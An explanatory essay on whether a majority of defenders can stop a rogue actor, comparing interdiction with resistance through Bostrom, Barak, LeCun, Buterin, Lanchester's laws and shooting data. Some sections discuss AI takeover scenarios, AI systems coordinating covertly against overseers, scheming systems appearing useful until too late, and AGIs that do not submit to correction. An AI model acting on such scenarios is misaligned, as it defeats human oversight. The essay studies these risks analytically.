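# When a Majority of Defenders Helps: Catching an Attacker in Preparation or Resisting the Attack

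## What does it mean to say that a rogue actor is outnumbered?

A rogue actor is a person, group or AI system that tries to cause mass harm against the will of nearly everyone else. The defender majority is the people, institutions and AI systems that would stop such an attacker if they could. People who study catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or hostile AI, disagree about how much safety this majority provides. Some find it reassuring because the defenders have far more labour, money and computing power than the attacker, and so should win. Whether they do depends a good deal on when they can use those resources.

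Suppose one attacker lives among a million people who would all stop the attack if they could. In the months beforehand, the attacker has to learn things, buy things, find somewhere to work and perhaps recruit helpers. A supplier may query an order, a neighbour may wonder about a smell, or a recruit may take fright and go to the police. Only one of the million has to notice, provided that word reaches someone who can act on it. In the minutes after the attack starts, most of the million are too far away to help. If the weapon is a bomb, nearly all of them hear of it after it has gone off, and their number doesn't protect the people standing next to it. If it is a pathogen, they have more time, and their hospitals, laboratories and willingness to stay at home can reduce the harm.

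The preparation phase runs from the attacker's first practical step to the start of the harmful act. The attack phase runs from that moment until the attack succeeds, burns out or meets something that stops it. A watcher is anyone or anything able to notice preparation and report it, which covers the neighbour and the frightened recruit but also an intelligence analyst or a monitoring program. Interdiction means stopping the attacker during the preparation phase, and it takes both a detection and someone able to act on it. Resistance is whatever stops or limits an attack after it has begun, from a guard to a vaccine. (Usage varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts under the heading "Resist" the measures that make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs, which partly overlaps with interdiction.)

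### Two chances to stop an attack

Let d be the chance of interdiction, and r the chance that resistance stops the attack once interdiction has failed. The attacker has to get past both:

chance of success = (1 − d)(1 − r)

With d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If resistance falls to r = 0.05, the success rate rises only to 9.5%. If r stays at 0.5 and detection falls to d = 0.5 instead, it rises to 25%. These values are illustrative, not estimates. Good detection limits the attacker's chance of success even if nobody resists; at d = 0.9, that chance cannot exceed 10%.

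A high r also limits the attacker's success. If r is 0.9, the attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time, even if nobody is watching, so the algebra alone is no reason to prefer catching attackers early. That preference is justified only if, for the attacks in question, d is high or easy to raise while r is low and hard to raise.

The definition of r covers only attackers who got through the preparation phase without being caught, and they are probably more careful or more capable than the average plotter. Resistance may therefore work less well against them, and anyone who estimates r from plots that fell apart will tend to overestimate it.

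*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) presents a model similar to the formula here, but with three layers of defence instead of two. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from occurring, response stops it before it reaches a global scale, and resilience keeps humanity alive even through a global catastrophe. The two-stage formula combines response and resilience into r, which loses some detail, since a society can be good at containing outbreaks and bad at feeding itself after one.

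People who protect nuclear sites also multiply two probabilities, but their defense works only if both steps succeed. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, defines the effectiveness of a site's protection as the chance that the guards interrupt an intruder multiplied by the chance that they then neutralize the intruder. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.45. In the two-stage formula, d = 0.9 and r = 0.5 give the defenders 0.95, because a society with two separate chances to stop an attacker needs only one of them to work.

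Interdiction by itself, though, is also a chain in which every step must succeed, as it is for the guards. *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, counts an intruder as interrupted only if someone detects the intrusion, the alarm gets through, and the responders still have enough time to respond. The same steps apply to a plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watchers notice nine plots in ten, report nine in ten of those they notice, and leave the police enough time in half of the cases they report. Then d = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4, so even with excellent watchers the attacker gets through the preparation phase more often than not.

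This is why a headcount alone does not determine d or r. A million people who do not know what to look for, or who notice something and do nothing, may leave d close to zero, while a single informer inside a five-person plot can push it close to one. As for r, doubling a city's population does not weaken a bomb. Additional people help only if they contribute to a particular step, such as watching the visible part of the preparation or making vaccine.

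An exchange about bioweapons illustrates how d could be high and r low for the same attackers and defenders. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the pessimistic view set out below and expects safety as long as defenders command more intelligence than attackers. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, he imagined 50 biologists trying to do maximum damage against 5,000 preparing for them, and liked the defenders' odds. One commenter objected that it could plausibly take more than 5,000 experts to keep deaths below 30% after a well-designed release of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The objection came with a concession that US intelligence agencies might find it pretty easy to stop such a project beforehand, at least if they tried. These are guesses in a comment thread, and Barak said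 he was no expert in biology.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

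The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and Bostrom gives it three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
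- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

In the clause about 99%, Bostrom grants the defenders a majority of more than ninety-nine to one. He holds that the world may still be vulnerable, because people can oppose an act without being able to prevent it. A reply to him therefore has to show that the majority can find the attacker in time or survive the attack, not just that almost everyone would oppose the attacker.

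He describes several kinds of vulnerability. Some arise from states with an incentive to strike first, some from millions of people each doing a little damage, and some from accidents. The kind that concerns rogue actors is Type-1, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely under the default condition. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his "easy nukes" example, he imagines that physics had turned out otherwise, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. Together they could bring civilization down without coordinating or even knowing of one another.

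Bostrom thinks that halving the residual of would-be attackers would achieve surprisingly little, and might cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, or a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. From a million to the whole of humanity is nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers lowers the total destruction by only about a third of one power, so it averts devastation only in the few cases where the old number was just enough to cause it and the new one is not. That works out at roughly 8%, which is within his range.

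Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, saying only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under the default condition. He thinks most people in science and technology assume the friendly version without arguing for it. For him, the dispute depends on whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap and simple procedures that cause catastrophic damage and that nobody can effectively govern.

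Evidence on that is hard to get. As Nielsen points out, the hypothesis is about all possible future technologies, so nobody can test it in the usual way, and a good record so far is weaker evidence than one would like. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains under a thin crust of oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have every reason to think their world friendly. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could light the deserts with a little oxygen and a strong spark, since magnesium can go on burning in carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

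### What decides whether anyone can intervene in time

Bostrom thinks that if a Type-1 vulnerability opened up, stabilizing it would take preventive policing good enough to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In the formula, d would have to be very close to one. He says that whether this is feasible depends on how long it takes to deploy the technology destructively, how observable the actions involved are, and whether watchers can tell them apart from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit.

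Time limits everything else watchers can do. They need a detection window, a part of the preparation phase when there is something to notice and still time to act. In one version of Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, so the window hardly exists. In his "moderately easy" version, five semi-skilled people work for a year, which gives neighbours, suppliers and wavering members of the team a long time to report the project.

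A long preparation helps the defenders only if it leaves traces, and the size of the majority ought to matter most in noticing them. If one passer-by in a thousand would notice a step, the attacker can take it fairly safely in a village but risks being caught in a crowded city. No number of passers-by would notice a step that happens entirely inside the attacker's head or behind a locked door.

Perhaps the hardest problem for the majority is that an attacker's preparations can look like permitted behaviour. In the easy-nukes world, the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people would handle these openly every day, so a watcher would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Adding watchers would produce more reports of harmless people without doing much to identify the attacker. Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He finds it plausible that a state could stabilize a considerable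 part of the Type-1 range by making full use of existing technology, though his sketch involves every citizen wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck.

### Why one success matters so much

Police forces never come close to d = 1, and societies live with that. Bostrom notes that many states try to prevent rape and murder, yet both continue. The harm to each victim may be total, but the society survives and can investigate, punish the offender, deter others and do better next time. Much of ordinary law enforcement happens after the fact. Bostrom makes the same point about pollution, where authorities can hold offenders to account later and can tolerate a few slipping through.

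When the harm is civilizational, deterrence does little to stop the people who matter, because the apocalyptic residual consists of those who would go ahead at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. The relevant measure also changes from the share of attacks that fail to the chance that none succeeds. In the best of the worked cases, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Stopping 95% of burglaries would be an excellent result for a police force, but if one success is enough for catastrophe, twenty independent attempts at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

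The number of attempts could also be large. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, and one in a million is about the ratio of attacker to defenders in the example at the start. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, tried once, and had the same 5% chance of success, about 400 would succeed. Most of them would probably never try, or would bungle it, but even far fewer attempts could destroy many cities.

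How reliable the defence has to be depends on how much damage one successful attack does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first, they build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. He judges that this might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would plausibly escape. In the second, they make a biological agent that kills billions from one point of release, and he expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Monitoring that caught nine in ten such teams would do a great deal of good in the nuclear case, but in the biological case it might only delay the destruction of civilization.

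None of this depends on whether humanity could go extinct. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation are as causes of extinction, but holds that the scale of such catastrophes strongly justifies efforts to prevent them. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the population is far below extinction, and a civilization that crossed it might still recover. Extinction is the extreme case, where recovery is impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that rebuilding institutions cannot reverse it.

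## What do optimists infer from the number of defenders?

Boaz Barak thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and pursues goals its makers never intended. This is the last of the six claims in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, which he states in their strongest form for readability. He claims only that no absolute level of intelligence would by itself doom humanity, because the outcome depends on what else exists alongside the rogue system.

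### Barak's argument from relative power

Barak assumes that the damage an attacker can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which by the estimates he cites has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A state with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita. Likewise, he thinks a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but one among many might not.

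The North Korean example supports less than it seems to. Other governments watched the country's nuclear programme for years before its first test in 2006, but they did not stop it from building the bombs. North Korea has not launched a nuclear attack, so no one has had to resist one. Deterrence is probably the reason, since the regime has a country to lose. Having more and richer opponents makes retaliation more credible, but that does little against the few undeterrable actors in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, or against an attacker nobody can find.

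Barak measures relative power by computing power, since he treats intelligence as roughly proportional to it. He divides computing power by use into causing harm, safety, and neutral work done for profit. He thinks the present order holds because the resources spent on defence and policing exceed those of criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. On this accounting, the neutral share does not count for the defenders. The owners of a data centre that serves advertisements would surely oppose a mass murderer, but their machines are not protecting anyone. So even if most owners oppose an attack, most computing power may not be used to defend against it. Barak seems aware of this, since he wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

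Barak's next premise is that intelligence amplifies attackers and defenders alike, so whoever dominates now should continue to dominate. He admits that the two gains may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defenders have 1,000 times the attackers' resources and need 50 times as much to stay safe. If AI makes attackers 100 times as effective and defenders 10 times, the defenders' effective advantage falls to 100, which is still enough. If it makes attackers 1,000 times as effective, the advantage falls to 10 and the defenders lose, even though none of them has changed sides. Barak answers that the amplification is not infinite, which is true but does not establish which of these cases we are in. The premise applies to both phases, since attackers can use extra intelligence to hide as well as to design weapons, and defenders can use it to search for attackers as well as to make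 vaccines, but the balance may differ between the phases.

Barak also suspects that the difficulty of very large attacks grows faster than the number of people they kill. He points out that killing a thousand people in a single terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, he guessed that destroying 99% of the population would be perhaps ten times as hard as destroying 90%. If he is right, defenders benefit in both phases. A harder attack takes more people, materials and time to prepare, which gives watchers more to notice. And if the last survivors are the hardest to reach, an attack that has begun may fail before it kills everyone.

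Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who raised mirror bacteria in that discussion, did not think the record of terrorism showed this. Terrorists may stop at smaller attacks because killing more people adds little to what they want. According to a later comment in the thread, killing 99% of people would be only about twice as hard as killing 90%, and a few survivors might not be safe anyway. For example, an AI system that controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of what its adversaries had would then hold about twice as much as all of them together. The balance of power that Barak's case rests on can therefore reverse during the attack. Barak agreed that an attack that killed 90% of people would not be very reassuring, and said he had raised the point only to explain the shape of the curve he expects.

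Barak's remaining premise is that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate unaligned ones, they will discover any dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. He gives the example of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that could make nuclear weapons cheaper to produce. Because he expects this early discovery, he rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. The warning would come before the preparation phase of any particular attack. Defenders could use it to track the equipment and its buyers, which would improve interdiction, or to stockpile countermeasures, which would improve resistance, and Barak does not choose between the two.

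He does offer evidence that governments can act. Bostrom assumed in 2019 that states have a limited capacity for prevention, and a year later many of them mobilized quickly against COVID-19 and confined people to their homes. But a lockdown is a form of resistance, because it comes after an outbreak that everybody knows about and doesn't require anyone to work out which of thousands of laboratories is making a weapon. The pandemic is better evidence that people will accept harsh measures in an emergency than that the police could find a plot beforehand.

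### Why Barak puts detection ahead of prevention

Barak separately claims that detection matters more than prevention. By prevention he mostly means training AI models to refuse harmful requests, which is much narrower than the prevention layer in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, as saying that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. Someone serious about building a biological or nuclear weapon will not give up when a chatbot refuses, but will piece the work together from public sources, human helpers and partial answers. Refusal also works badly on questions with innocent uses. If 90% of the people who ask something about biology mean well and 10% do not, it may not be possible to tell them apart from the question alone.

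Barak's main argument is that an attacker needs only one answer to beat refusals but must go unnoticed in every query to beat detection. Suppose each query has an independent 5% chance of triggering an investigation. Someone who needs 50 queries then escapes notice only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If instead a refusal system fails 5% of the time, someone who tries 50 times gets an answer in about 92% of cases. Monitors can also use a lower threshold than refusals can, because flagging an innocent user takes only investigators' time and doesn't affect the answer. Barak expects that safety may require more computing power for monitoring than for producing the answers, and he acknowledges that this monitoring conflicts with privacy.

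This part of his case depends almost entirely on the preparation phase, and his historical examples fit it better than they fit the argument from relative power. He remarks that in successful large attacks such as Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and October 7, more intelligence, in both senses of the word, could often have helped the defender most. Each time, the stronger side failed to recognize the preparations in time. The argument about queries works only if someone can see them, and an attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private machines sends no queries to a company that might raise the alarm.

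### LeCun's good AI and Buterin's air filters

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants powerful models to be available for that kind of download. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME that society should open the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". After that, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." Asked what would happen if someone programmed an AI system to dominate, he said that smarter, good AI systems would take down the badly behaved ones, "the same way we have police or armies."

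The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police hold the legal monopoly. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. This does not really meet the objection, because people still get shot before the police arrive, even though the police are far stronger than any single gunman.

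LeCun does not say when the good systems would step in, but "taking them down" suggests a fight with a system that is already misbehaving. An earlier version of the idea, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes and LeCun labelled as not really serious, is explicit about this. If someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. The narrow system would win with the same computing power because the other would have to spend some of its effort taking over the world. This argument depends on specialization and does not need a majority. It also assumes that the defender knows which system to attack.

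He has since left Meta, and Brown University (2026) describes him as executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. He still supports open release. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his charge that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal." Open release gives defenders better tools, but it also stops AI companies from seeing users' queries, and Barak's detection argument depends on their seeing them. The two optimists' proposals for making the majority useful therefore partly conflict.

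Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the clearest case for resistance in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay responds to AI 2027, a scenario in which a superhuman AI system exterminates humanity. Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install "a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings" by the same year. More speculatively, he imagines tiny air filters inside the body and an automatic process that turns the discovery of a new pathogen into instructions for tuning a person's immune system against it. None of these defenses requires catching the attacker, but the defenders have to install them beforehand, and someone has to let the second-strongest AI into the buildings.

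### Many dangerous technologies, many chances to fail

A commenter on Barak's post thought he had left out how many different threats the defenders would face. Superintelligent systems might compress a century of technological progress into five years, and some of the resulting technologies would be very lethal. The aligned systems would have to defend against every one of these, each with enough lead time. If there were ten such technologies and the defenders had an independent 90% chance of coping with each, they would cope with all ten only about 35% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since defenders who handle one new weapon well are more likely to handle the next.

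otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, have a similar worry, which they call the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then the defence as a whole has failed. This is close to true by definition. What remains open is whether such a domain exists, and they mention deadly bioweapons as a plausible one.

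Barak took the commenter to be claiming that attackers have an infinite advantage, and saw no reason to believe that. He repeated that he was not guaranteeing a good outcome. The unaligned systems would have to be "completely dominated", with a gap like that between the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia. If the rogue side were that weak, he thought, the others should be able to hold it off.

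The commenter agreed that the ratio is probably finite for the vast majority of technologies, but replied that a finite requirement can still be impossible to meet in practice. Humanity could not have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, although stopping asteroids is possible in principle. This reasoning seems valid to me, whatever the true ratios are.

Even if some number of defenders would be enough, the existing defenders may be too few or unable to act in time.

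The commenter thought resistance might be impossible in practice for a few technologies. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a disturbance would tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in its path. There might be no way to stop it once it had started, so the only effective defence would be to prevent anyone from triggering it, perhaps through mass surveillance. In the two-stage formula, this means r is zero and the outcome depends only on d.

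Greenblatt thinks that people could win a war against a rogue AI system, even one substantially more capable than humans. He also guesses that defence is not at a great disadvantage once technology approaches its limits. But defence could require great sacrifices, and he mentions the possibility that every human would have to live inside a maximum-security biological laboratory.

### Whether the defenders may act

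Defenders who are strong enough to stop an attacker may still hold back or be held back. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers why powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most human intellectual work) might fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He thinks the world is unlikely to adopt the options he sees as feasible, which are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that do not submit to human correction.

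Trust is hard to supply because waiting for human approval makes a defender safe but also slow, so it may lose to a system that does not wait. If the defender acts without approval, people have good reason to fear it, even if its intentions are excellent.

The law also puts defenders at a related disadvantage, according to otto.barten and Martin. An AI system that does what its owners intend will have to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A rogue system can spread to hacked servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into helping it. They suggest that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. They compare the defensive AI to existing institutions. A private security firm has few powers outside its clients' own systems. The police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only within their territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad,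 but may start a war by doing so.

These limits matter most during the preparation phase, when much of what an attacker does may still be legal. Once an attack is under way, few people would dispute the right to fight it. The objection is weaker where preparation is already a crime, as conspiracy and the possession of certain materials are in many countries. Legislators could also widen the powers of defensive systems, although otto.barten and Martin warn that looser rules could themselves become a threat.

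Optimists also note that a lawful system may have access to money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, none of which a fugitive system can count on. Whether these advantages outweigh the fugitive's freedom to break the law probably varies by domain. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present, but it calls such ratings speculative and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

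### Which side would AI systems be on?

In all these arguments, optimists assume that the rogue side is small. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks what would happen if it were not. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can do remotely. Training takes about 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more hardware, and their number might soon reach billions.

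Karnofsky accepts the optimists' view that numbers and resources matter, but argues that the numbers could favour AI systems, even ones no cleverer than people. Spreading AI among many companies and governments would not restore a balance of power if the systems shared goals that conflicted with humanity's and were willing to coordinate. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

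Optimists can reply that a large conspiracy would be hard to hide. One commenter expected companies to oversee their AI systems largely with other AI systems, and quite effectively, which would make a common front against humanity somewhat unlikely. Karnofsky answered that good techniques for controlling AI couldn't be taken for granted, and that he was asking only whether AI systems could win if they tried. The commenter then asked how the systems would come to trust each other. If they emailed one another, their overseers could read the messages, or pose as an AI system and ask about the plans. The commenter thought that nearly every proposed means of coordination would also help people with oversight. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't address this question because it assumes that the systems coordinate. If the commenter is right, a rogue majority would be dangerous once it attacked, but it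 would have to hide a lot of communication beforehand, unless the systems were so alike that they needed little.

Under Barak's own post, another commenter raised a milder version of the objection. The commenter agreed that things would probably be fine if power were spread over many projects and most superintelligences were aligned at any given time, but expected neither. Companies that were careful about alignment would move more slowly, the commenter argued, so the most powerful systems would tend to be misaligned. Barak replied that an AI system has to be aligned to be useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in alignment. The commenter answered that a scheming system would also appear useful until it was too late. On that view, a count of apparent defenders could be badly wrong, and the error would be discovered only when the attack began.

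### Two versions of the optimistic claim

The claim that a rogue actor is safely outnumbered can rest on interdiction, which means stopping an attack while it is being prepared. The argument is that preparing a catastrophic attack takes so much work, over so long a time and where so many people could detect it, that one of them will notice and alert someone able and allowed to stop it. This could be true even if nobody could withstand the weapon itself. The argument fails if the preparation is short, private or indistinguishable from ordinary work, or if the people who are warned do nothing. Barak's argument for detection is of this kind.

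The claim can also rest on resistance, meaning that the defenders have so much more labour, money and computing power that they can stop even a surprise attack, or keep its harm below a catastrophic level. Buterin's filters are an example, and so is LeCun's good AI on the most natural reading. This version could be true even if nobody was watching the attacker, but it fails if a single weapon takes far more resources to defend against than to use, or if the attack is over before the defenders can respond.

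## How much do numbers help once an attack has begun?

A majority can defeat an attack it did not see coming only if each extra defender adds something during the attack. How much each one adds depends on the kind of fight. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out two simple cases during the First World War.

### Lanchester's laws

The linear law describes one-against-one fighting, as with swords in a narrow pass, where the soldiers at the back wait to fight. A side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by the effectiveness of each. A hundred defenders match five attackers in strength if each attacker is 20 times as effective as a defender.

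The square law describes aimed fire, where everyone can shoot at any enemy. The larger side gains twice, because it fires more shots and its enemy has to divide its own shots among more people. Let D and A be the numbers of defenders and attackers still fighting, and let p and q be the rates at which one defender and one attacker put enemies out of action:

dD/dt = −qA and dA/dt = −pD

Under these equations, pD² − qA² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its size. Each of the five attackers now has to be 400 times as effective as a defender for the two sides to be equal (100² ÷ 5²).

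Suppose, however, that only two of the hundred defenders are present when the attack starts. The attackers then outnumber them 5 to 2. They win under the linear law if each is more than 40% as effective as a defender, and under the square law if each is more than 16% as effective (2² ÷ 5²).

The other 98 may still come, but under the square law the outcome depends heavily on whether they come together. Suppose there are five attackers, each 20 times as effective as a defender. If all hundred defenders fight at once, they win, losing only two or three people. If they arrive in pairs, each pair joining after the last has fallen, all hundred die and about four of the attackers survive. Under the linear law the order of arrival makes no difference, because those at the back could not have fought anyway.

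Real battles don't fit either law neatly, and both laws assume that the sides fight until one is gone. But someone who wants to kill a crowd can succeed without defeating the police, by finishing before they arrive. The number of defenders used in either law should therefore include only those who can reach the fight in time and help.

### How shooting attacks in the United States end

Public shootings give some evidence of what people at the scene can do. *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025), from ALERRT, a police training centre at Texas State University that works with the FBI, covers 597 attacks. A single attacker carried out 97.5% of them. About 93% involved guns, and the rest involved vehicles or blades.

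| How the attack ended | Before police arrived | After police arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker fled | 187 | – |
| Attacker died by suicide | 81 | 47 |
| Civilians shot the attacker | 27 | – |
| Civilians subdued the attacker | 53 | – |
| Police shot the attacker | – | 132 |
| Police subdued the attacker | – | 54 |
| Attacker surrendered | – | 16 |
| **Total** | **348 (58%)** | **249 (42%)** |

More than half of the attacks ended before the police arrived, usually because the attackers fled or killed themselves, as 268 did. Civilians shot or subdued 80 attackers, or 13% of the total. RAND's *Bystander and Security Response* also reports that bystanders stopped 13% of attacks between 2000 and 2013 by restraining the shooter, though those years overlap with the years ALERRT covers.

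The police are rarely far away by ordinary standards. Blair, Nichols and colleagues, in *Civilian Response to Active Shooter Events*, put their average arrival time at three minutes, and say that they then need several more minutes to find and stop the shooter. In the four school attacks in the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025), officers arrived on average 1 minute 48 seconds after dispatch, while the attacks lasted 3 minutes 18 seconds on average from the first shot. Three of the four shooters had killed themselves before the police got there. (The two clocks start at different moments, since nobody dispatches a patrol car until someone has called for help.)

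The FBI also counts attempts to intervene, whether or not they stopped the attack. Between 2020 and 2024, civilians tried to intervene in 20 of 223 incidents, and security staff in seven. Nine civilians were killed or wounded in the attempts. The only civilian intervention recorded in 2024 was at a high school in Perry, Iowa. The man who intervened died of his wounds ten days later, and the shooter died by suicide.

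The newest FBI edition came out in late July 2026 and covers 2025. It lists 34 incidents, up from 24 the year before, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* counts only five in which police killed the shooter or the shooter committed suicide when police arrived, and concludes that 85% ended without police intervention. That understates the role of police, because it treats every arrest and surrender as if they had contributed nothing. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) uses a narrower definition and counts 20 attacks in 2025. The perpetrator was killed in 35% of them, apprehended in 30%, died by suicide in 20% and fled in 15%.

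All these figures depend on what the compilers include. The FBI leaves out gang violence, domestic disputes and shootings connected with other crimes. Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, lists three school attacks from 2025 that he thinks met the FBI's definition but are missing from its report. In one, bystanders subdued a gunman in the lobby of a Texas high school. ALERRT's totals change as its compilers find more cases. Its list also records how each attack ended but not why. Some attackers may have fled because people had locked the doors or fought back, so 13% probably understates what bystanders achieved.

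Even so, the share is low given that one person typically faces a shop, a school or a street full of people. Unlike the 98 absent defenders in the example, these people are present, but most are unarmed and surprised, and whoever moves first takes most of the risk. Many protect themselves by running or hiding. Half of the attacks in ALERRT's tally killed or wounded no more than four people, usually a small part of the crowd. Getting away works against a gunman because he has to aim at people one after another, but it works much less well against an explosion. If Barak is right that very large attacks are disproportionately hard to carry out, the difficulty may lie in the planning and not in anything the victims can do.

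### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The people in the lobby did not all need to be brave or strong, since one successful tackle protects everyone. Other defences work differently. In a 1983 article on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid for them, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a group.

Sometimes the group's protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. After a bombing, twice as many blood donors can give roughly twice as much blood, and twice as many rescuers can search more rubble until they get in each other's way. In these cases, a majority helps in proportion to its size if its members arrive in time to save people.

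Hirshleifer illustrated protection that depends on the weakest link with a round, flat island where each citizen owns a slice of land and builds the stretch of sea wall at its edge. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch and floods everyone. A shared computer network can be similar if an intruder who gets into one badly maintained machine can reach the rest. More members then make the group less safe, unless the careful ones help the careless. If each of 100 people has an independent 99% chance of keeping their stretch sound, the whole wall holds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

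In the best-shot case, only the most successful effort counts. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of anti-missile batteries firing at a single incoming warhead, where one hit saves the city and a second adds nothing. Having many defenders helps even when each is unlikely to succeed. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each give about a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The gain depends on the attempts being different. If all the batteries use the same faulty radar, a hundred may do no better than one.

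Hirshleifer was mainly interested in how much people would contribute voluntarily. People on the island have little reason to shirk, because anyone who neglects their own wall floods themselves along with everybody else. Shirking is tempting in the best-shot case, where each person can hope that someone else will act. This may be part of why crowds so seldom overpower a gunman, although fear also explains a good deal.

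The attacker can also affect which case applies. An attacker who can choose among a hundred guarded stations will pick the one with the worst guard. The defence is then only as good as its weakest link, even though it may look like a total effort, and adding guards at the other stations does not help.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Defenders can close such gaps if they have enough resources to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how the relative ease of attack and defence changes as both sides invest more while the ratio between their investments stays the same. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

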